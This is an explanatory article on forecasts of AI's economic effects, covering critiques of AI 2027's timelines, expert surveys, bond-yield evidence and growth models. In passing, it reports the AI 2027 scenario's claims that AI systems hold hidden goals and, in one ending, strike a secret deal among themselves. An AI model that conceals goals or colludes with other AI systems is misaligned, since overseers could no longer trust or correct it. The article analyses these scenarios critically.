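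The people who wrote the predictions also chose what to grade and how to combine the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some independent evidence from a survey of forecasters. The forecasters overestimated progress on tests overall, and those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts. Epoch AI doesn't think the group as a whole should change its views much because of this.

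None of the grades so far test the story's growth predictions, because the boom starts only at the end of 2027. Revenue is the closest measure to an economic indicator, but $20 billion is less than 0.1% of US GDP. The claims about AI systems' hidden goals are even harder to grade because, as a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out, nobody can check them until something goes visibly wrong.

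### Criticism of the timelines model

The model that dated superhuman coding attracted the most detailed criticism. It extended METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every four months since 2024. In one version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, much as Roodman's curve for world output does. If the first doubling takes four months, the total for infinitely many is:

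4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

AI's current abilities then make little difference to the forecast. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours, from two starting points.

| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 52 months | 30 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

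Making the AI 900 times less capable at the start delays the result by more than three years in the ordinary exponential case, but by only about six months in the accelerating one. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get shorter, which a few years of data can't establish.

AI Futures Project responded in July 2025 by changing the model, which moved its median date a year and a half later. It also replaced a graph in the scenario because the curve had not come from the model. That mistake affects the grading too, since time horizons in 2025 grew at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the original graph but 104 percent of the pace predicted by the corrected one.

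The forecasters relied only partly on the model. Its median date for superhuman coding was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have undiscovered flaws. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped produce the timelines forecast, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group concedes that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. The group now gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

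months to automation = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for automation, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, or spring 2028. But estimates of present uplift range from 1.04 in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low, to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the other inputs unchanged, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives autumn 2027. The new method is easier to interpret, but it depends on present uplift, which nobody has measured well.

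Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident in his forecast because estimates based on uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave him about the same date. The estimates are not fully independent, since he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have chosen values that fit what it already believed. It now makes its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't count against the forecasts if governments or companies hold AI back.

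The writers' forecast dates moved later during 2025 and somewhat earlier in 2026. By summer 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the 2025 change to mean that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade, but that interpretation is out of date.

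### The probability of a detailed story

Even if the timelines model were right, the story as a whole would almost certainly be wrong, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the number of steps and these conditional probabilities.

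| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Adding events to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people are bad at allowing for this conjunction problem. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario couldn't happen without the break. A cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, so a well-written scenario can make readers more confident than they should be.

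An outcome can be likely even if every story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose there are 20 different ways for AI to automate its own research by 2030, each with a 2 percent chance, and at most one of them can happen. Each story is 98 percent likely to be false, but the outcome has a 40 percent chance. *AI 2027* is meant as one representative path. This argument works only if the paths can fail separately. If AI never acquires good research judgment, for example, most of the 20 paths fail together.

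The growth forecast is also more likely to come true than the whole story. The boom of 2028 happens in both endings, so it doesn't depend on how the committee votes or whether the AI systems make a secret deal. It requires AI to automate research, that automation to lead quickly to much better robots, and governments to let robot factories spread. If the whole story takes ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance, and the boom requires only five of them, the boom has a 33 percent chance and the whole story 11 percent.

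Economic models also depend on several assumptions at once. Acemoglu multiplied four uncertain inputs to get his estimate of 0.71 percent, and the chance that all four are exactly right is practically zero. But if one input is 20 percent too low, the result is also 20 percent too low, which is still useful. A narrative scenario is more fragile because if one step fails, everything that follows it may not happen.

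A scenario has to state assumptions that a model can leave unstated. Korinek and Suh set their model to reach full automation within 20 years, without specifying who builds the machines or which laws change. *AI 2027* has to say that governments suspend regulations in special zones, that workers follow instructions from AI, and that, in one of its endings, a tenth of US car factories switch to robots. A labour lawyer or a production engineer can judge those claims without knowing growth theory.

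The AI Futures Project invites critics of *AI 2027* to find the first point where they think the story goes wrong and write their own version from there. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's short alternative, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. In *AI 2027*, AI does most of OpenBrain's research by June of that year.

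## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and market prices

A growth model or a scenario reflects the judgment of a few authors. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect the judgments of dozens or hundreds of people, and bond prices combine those of investors who lose money when they are wrong. Pooling judgments partly cancels out individual errors, but not errors that most of the group share. No group has a track record of forecasting what happens when machines can do most human work.

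### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how technology might change the world. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. Asterisk Magazine reports that the median superforecaster initially put the probability at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent.

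Forecasts for 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so the institute rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's answers. To do well, a superforecaster had to understand which arguments the AI experts found persuasive. Participants also read each other's arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the experts' median was ten times as high, up from five times at the start.

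A single year of growth above 15 percent is a much weaker condition than lasting explosive growth, and could even follow a disaster. If a war cut world output by 20 percent, a full recovery within one year would mean growth of 25 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 50 percent chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100, so their disagreement with the AI experts, who gave 25 percent, is larger than the 25-point gap between the estimates.

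The groups also disagreed about extinction. In the institute's published results, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Forecasters answered separate questions about growth and extinction, so the medians don't give the chance that a boom and extinction both happen. For someone who held both of the AI experts' medians, that chance could be anywhere from zero, if extinction could come only without a boom, to 3 percent, if extinction could come only after a boom.

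The institute then ran a follow-up with 22 people who started with very different beliefs about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours on the subject over two months, and each side had to summarise the other's main arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge, so a lack of time or attention probably doesn't explain the disagreement in the tournament.

### Growth forecasts for three levels of AI progress

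The survey by Karger and colleagues separated the question of how capable AI will become from the question of what it will then do to the economy, which the tournament had combined. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The results group the 52 company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". Participants took about eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts received $100 an hour.

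Only 3 percent of the 4,866 invited economists and AI experts completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and had published less in leading journals. Only two came from the sample of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and continent, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a stronger interest in AI.

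Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
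| Rapid | Outperform all freelance software engineers; do years of research in months or days | 14% | 13% | 18% |

They then forecast US growth, both overall and for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
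| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median is close to 30 percent, even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists are still optimistic by official standards. Karger and colleagues compared nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the White House budget office's was 2.8 percent.

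It may seem odd that economists expect substantial progress in AI and almost no change in growth. But their answers fit together. For 2025–2029 their medians are 2.0 percent growth with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives:

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent

Even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. In their written explanations, they most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues report that participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

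The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario. For 2045–2049, their median estimates were a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Some thought unrest or a mass exit from work could reduce GDP. Growth of 3.5 percent would have a precedent, since US growth averaged 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973, although the population was growing faster then.

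Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have encouraged participants to stay close to past growth rates, because it displayed historical data prominently next to the questions. They also compared their results with those of a separate panel that the institute surveyed in February 2026. That panel thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

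### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Cunningham concluded from his compilation of forecasts that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring the sources of variation in their participants' forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance into four parts. These are the results for economists' growth forecasts.

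| Source of variation | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation reflects individual economists' stated uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect growth.

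This result depends on how large an effect the participants expect AI to have. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress instead raises growth from 3 to 30 percent, the same change in probability adds 3.6 points. Disagreement about AI progress therefore matters little among people who expect modest effects, but could matter a lot in Cunningham's compilation, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

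The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecasts. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, the calculation counts the resulting difference in growth as disagreement about economics. Correcting this would probably not reverse the result. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a 17 to 60 percent chance, and growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios. By a rough estimate, that accounts for two of the 16.1 percentage points.

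### Conditional forecasts and the wording of scenarios

A conditional forecast lets readers who disagree about AI still use the economists' knowledge of the economy. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rapid progress, 30 percent of moderate and 20 percent of slow can weight the economists' growth figures by those probabilities, which gives 2.8 percent for 2025–2029. Conditional forecasts could also help researchers separate mistakes about AI from mistakes about growth, if a panel judged after 2030 which scenario had come closest to reality.

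But participants can give different answers because they imagine different things, and the rapid scenario allows a wide range of outcomes because it has no upper limit. An AI system that barely meets the description in late 2030 and a superintelligence that arrives in 2027 both count as rapid progress.

The scenario is also ambiguous about cost. Karger and colleagues told participants that an ability counts only if AI can do the work at least as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but AI could turn out to be far cheaper. If it cost exactly as much as a worker, replacing the worker would save nothing, and Acemoglu's formula would give no gain in productivity. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth of 30 percent a year was possible only if AI workers were cheap enough. Two economists could agree on every ability in the scenario but assume different costs, and so have very different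 economies in mind.

The description of robots also matters, because growth models produce the fastest growth when machines can do physical as well as cognitive work. Robots can "assist" in any home or factory in the paper's summary of the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues write in the institute's shorter summary for general readers that robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Participants read a longer description than either. Those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that ambiguity had little effect on the results. But slow robotics is a weak link that would keep growth low, so some of the low forecasts may be for a world where AI still can't do much physical work.

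The instructions also reminded participants that regulation, social norms and technical problems could delay the use of AI. The reminder is reasonable because the scenarios describe AI's abilities, not its adoption. However, it may have led participants to think more about slow adoption than about how capable AI could speed adoption up.

### Interest rates as a test of expectations

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using real interest rates, the rates lenders earn after inflation, to find out what investors expect from AI. Investors who buy long-term bonds lose money if they are wrong about 2050, while survey participants do not.

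Consider a person who can either spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Lending returns 1 + r dollars, but there are three reasons to value that money less than money today. People prefer to have things sooner, they may not live to spend the money, and if they will be richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to them. The interest rate has to compensate for all three:

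1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, γ is risk aversion (how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer) and h is the hazard rate, the yearly probability of extinction. When all the rates are small, this is close to:

r ≈ ρ + γg + h

The next table sets ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.

| What investors expect | Growth (g) | Hazard rate (h) | Real interest rate (r) |
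|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Faster growth | 5% | 0 | 6% |
| Ordinary growth and a risk of extinction | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% |

Expecting either fast growth or extinction gives people less reason to save, which raises the interest rate, so a high rate doesn't show which of the two investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the extreme cases "bliss" and "doom" and show that they have the same effect on asset prices. Extra money would be worth little or nothing in either case, because people would be dead or already able to have anything they want. A low rate is more informative because it is evidence against both.

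The strength of that evidence depends on how confident investors would have to be. Suppose they assign probability p to bliss or doom arriving before a 30-year bond pays out. The payment would be worth nothing to them in either case, so the bond's price falls by the fraction p and its annual yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Chance of bliss or doom within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield, percentage points |
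|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

If investors were nearly certain of either outcome, yields would be far above their normal range. A 10 percent chance would raise yields by a third of a point, which would be hard to notice because many other things move them that much.

For the test to work, interest rates have to follow growth expectations. Chow and colleagues checked this with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates over 10, 15 and 20 years went with faster growth over the same periods. They found a similar relationship in 89 countries using professional forecasts of inflation. Earlier studies had mostly found a weak or negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, which can themselves slow growth when they are high.

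The evidence is still limited because inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, which leaves very few separate 20-year periods to compare. Growth in those periods varied by a few percentage points at most, so applying the relationship to growth of 30 percent is a large extrapolation.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. As of March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's high growth expectations, a gap Halperin discusses in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

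Share prices are a less useful test because they could move in either direction. Faster growth could raise company profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those future profits are worth today, and a risk of extinction would reduce it further.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the most basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula treats growth as more of the same consumption. If AI instead led to treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them, and interest rates could fall.

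Extinction is also hard to bet on. An investor who expects it can borrow money and spend it early, but can't collect a profit if they're right and has to repay the loan if the world survives. A minority convinced of the danger might therefore have little effect on prices. Chow and colleagues cite research linking people's risk of death to how much they save, but one person's death differs from extinction, which would also kill the children many people save for.

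### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

The level of interest rates also depends on government debt, central bank policy and many other factors, so a sharper test is whether rates change when investors learn something new about AI. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. Their original paper covered 2023 and 2024, and a revised version covered 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. If releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen.

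*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2026) finds that bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline is more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities and lasts about six weeks after the release. It seems to begin before the release date, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Interest rates move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample, so the declines could have been due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing the real release dates with dates drawn at random from the same years. For many bonds, the declines were larger than chance would explain. The pattern didn't depend on any one, two or three releases, and it remained broadly the same when they controlled for economic news and market volatility. The comparison is fair only if the companies' release dates don't tend to coincide with other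 news that lowers yields.

They also separated good news about AI progress from bad. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has a question on when the first general AI system will arrive. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast date moved earlier around it. Yields fell mainly around those releases, while the changes around the others were smaller and not statistically significant. If investors were simply reacting to this forecast, yields should have risen on bad news, but they did not. However, forecasts on other Metaculus questions suggest that even the "bad" releases were mildly good news about AI.

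Using a formula like the one above with γ at 2, they estimate that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that it instead lowered the yearly probability of bliss or doom by 0.098 points. These estimates are suspiciously large. If 30 releases each lowered expected growth by 0.049 points, the total would be about 1.5 points, close to the average growth rate of US income per person since 1820. Either much of the effect fades after six weeks, or the formula leaves out something important.

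### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists think yields can fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth. One reason is that the gains may go to a small group. In a model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving decisions set the price of safe bonds then expect to consume less in the future, so they accept a lower return.

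An earlier model by Maresca, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives the opposite result. In it, people race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise. So even the direction of the effect depends on how people expect the gains from AI to be divided, which the simple formula leaves out.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi also summarise, is that yields fall if the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households. These households save a large share of their income, so the supply of savings grows and demand for safe assets rises.

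The US budget could be another cause. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises much more than government spending, so the government becomes better able to repay its debt. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 0.7 points in one passage and 1.0 in another. Ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points in the fifteen days around a release. If the lower figure is right, investors would need to have raised their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points to cause that fall. A decline in yields can therefore mean that investors expect slightly faster growth or noticeably slower growth, depending on the model.

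The budget explanation holds only if Congress doesn't spend the extra revenue or cut taxes. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper also found similar declines in corporate bond yields, which a stronger government budget explains less directly.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around releases of closed models, which stay under the developer's control, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that investors care who will receive the gains, since open models let more companies share in them. But splitting a small sample of releases into two groups makes a chance result more likely.

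Corporate investment suggests much higher growth expectations than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital investment of the five largest US technology firms, which was $380 billion in 2025 and was expected to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter conclude from this spending and from industry forecasts that expected GDP growth is high, though very uncertain. However, the managers of a few companies made these investment decisions, and some may be investing mainly to keep up with rivals. The profits could also come from income that now goes to workers or other firms, so the investment could pay off with a much smaller rise in GDP.

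## Studies that run economic models on scenarios

Several studies run an economic model on a scenario that spells out what AI will cost and how many firms will use it. Survey forecasts and bond yields reveal little about these assumptions. For each year, the scenario supplies inputs such as the share of work AI can do, the share firms actually give it, and how much they save each time. The model then calculates output, wages and sometimes employment.

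Korinek and Suh, like the Anthropic Institute, choose the path of AI progress in advance. Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE instead calculate it from investment in computing, so a growing economy also speeds up AI progress.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh's 2024 model treats human work as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises as technology improves. The results depend on how quickly it rises and on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

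Korinek and Suh model three scenarios. In the first, there are always harder tasks left to automate, so automation never finishes and the economy grows much as it has in the past. In the other two, task difficulty has a limit, and machines can do every task after twenty years in one scenario and after five in the other. In the twenty-year scenario, growth reaches about 18 percent a year while wages collapse.

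Before the collapse, automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, where an extra worker is worth less, while investment pushes them up by giving workers more machines to work with. Wages can therefore rise for years while machines take over more work. But once machines can do everything, no employer has to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost $15,000 a year. At that cost, pay for comparable work would fall to about the same amount, however rich the owners of the machines became. Output would then grow as fast as those owners could build more machines.

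### Computing power, automation and investment in one loop

In Davidson's model and GATE, developers spend money on chips and better algorithms, which lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. In models like these, the speed of automation depends heavily on how much more computing power the hardest tasks need than the easiest. Suppose effective computing power, which counts chips and algorithms together, grows tenfold each year. Going from automating the first task to automating the last then takes four years if the last task needs 10,000 times as much computing power as the first, and six years if it needs a million times as much.

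*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's model, which it calls an integrated assessment model by analogy with climate models that link warming to the economy. One part of the model converts investment into effective computing power. A second converts computing power into automated tasks and "digital workers", and a third calculates output and how much of it is reinvested in AI.

Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho report in a post for Epoch AI that, with GATE's default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back more, since tasks in GATE are poor substitutes for one another (the default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.61).

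Such fast growth at such a low level of automation makes more sense as a level effect that arrives quickly. Suppose AI does 30 percent of all work, measured by pay, at almost no cost, and the displaced workers all move to the other 70 percent. The economy's effective labour supply then rises by a factor of at most:

(1/0.7)^(1/(1 − σ)) = (1/0.7)^2.56 ≈ 2.5

Once capital had caught up, output would have grown by the same factor, enough for five years of 20 percent growth. Growth could stay that high for longer only if AI automated more tasks.

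The GATE team doesn't treat the model's results as forecasts. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely", and lead author Ege Erdil has declined to adopt the 30 percent figure as his own forecast for the United States. The team therefore added three optional frictions. The first makes developers underinvest because they can't capture all the benefits of their research. The second makes investors see a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to the remaining tasks. In the calculation above, this would reduce the gain from 2.5-fold to about 1.7-fold.

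With all three frictions switched on in GATE, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation, so the frictions mostly determine how much automation explosive growth requires.

GATE's investment figures are much harder to reconcile with reality. In the default run, the optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of world output. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion that year. The model's figure is so high partly because it assumes that a benevolent planner who can foresee the future decides how much to invest. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so the planner is willing to pay enormous sums to automate their work sooner. Adding both underinvestment and investor uncertainty to the model lowers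 the share only to about 15 percent.

Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that GATE may have flaws that investors can see. Either way, the mismatch undermines GATE's dates, because the default run reaches 23 percent growth in 2027 partly through investment in 2025 that never happened.

GATE also does not separately model robotics or slow adoption by firms, either of which could delay growth, and it leaves out productivity gains outside AI, which would add to growth. Given these limitations, Potlogea and Ho conclude only that it is hard to justify giving explosive growth this century a chance below 1 percent or above 99 percent. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament was not far from the lower of those two figures, giving a 2.5 percent chance of even one year of growth above 15 percent.

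### AI as a tool or as an agent

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme policies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI agents perform tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Sytsma ran a growth model many times with randomly drawn parameters. On average, annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World (the median difference is 2.6 points), and the economy is about 3.6 times larger by 2045.

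The 3.6 figure is a poor guide to a typical run. An extra 3.8 points of growth a year for twenty years makes an economy about 2.1 times larger, and an extra 2.6 points makes it 1.7 times larger. The 3.6 probably reflects a minority of runs with explosive growth, some of which leave Agent World several orders of magnitude ahead. The differences are largest when agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, in which case Agent World's growth is at least 25 points higher by 2045. Replacing only some of the researchers has a much smaller effect.

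Sytsma estimates that giving up Agent World would cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. To justify that cost, keeping AI as a tool would have to bring benefits worth at least as much, such as greater safety or stability. But the comparison assumes that researchers have already made the agents safe, so it leaves out any accidents that keeping AI as a tool might prevent.

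### The Anthropic Institute's inputs for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, covers workers in more detail than any of these studies. Korinek and colleagues divide US jobs into two groups. The first is cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers. The second is all other jobs, which AI does not directly affect in the model. Each scenario describes AI with five inputs.

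| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

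Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work that AI does or helps with. This share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and rises to 4, 12 or 30 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario. The use of AI therefore nearly triples in three and a half years even in the modest scenario, and grows 21-fold in the extreme one.

Some of these inputs have better support than others. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, at work. The 10 percent is a judgment. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms use AI for only part of their work. The modest scenario's value in the last row has a historical basis, since new tasks appeared about half as fast as machines took over old ones between 1987 and 2017. The extreme scenario assumes that no new tasks appear.

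Two further inputs determine how easily displaced office workers find other jobs. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work switches from one group of occupations to the other. The extreme scenario assumes that searching for a job in the other group is about four times harder than usual. Korinek and colleagues can't estimate this from data on AI because AI has not yet displaced many workers.

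The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 in every scenario, somewhat above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. It applies even between AI and human work on the same task, so a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are as hard to substitute for each other as a contract review and a bricklayer's work. If clients would accept either kind of review, they could switch to the cheaper one much faster than in the model, and more lawyers would lose their jobs.

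### Output, wages and unemployment in 2030

The scenarios hardly differ before 2028. These are the results for the start of 2030.

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
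| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

US growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999, so even the substantial scenario would be exceptional. Overall unemployment in the extreme scenario exceeds the peak of just below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

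Wages outside cognitive work rise because a larger economy needs more builders and electricians, and few office workers can move into those jobs quickly. The division into two groups is crude, however. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* counts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, as cognitive workers, but Anthropic's accompanying interactive web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, mentions nursing as a less exposed job that displaced programmers could move into.

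In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. They receive 45 percent of income instead of about 60 percent, but the economy is 32 percent larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The entire gain goes to owners of capital. Restoring the income that cognitive workers lose would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare.

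These results depend heavily on how much capital the economy can add. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues put the normal stock at 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital would be worth about $66 trillion. That is roughly half of what the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030. The model doesn't include decisions about saving, and some of the money can come from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model supplies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would.

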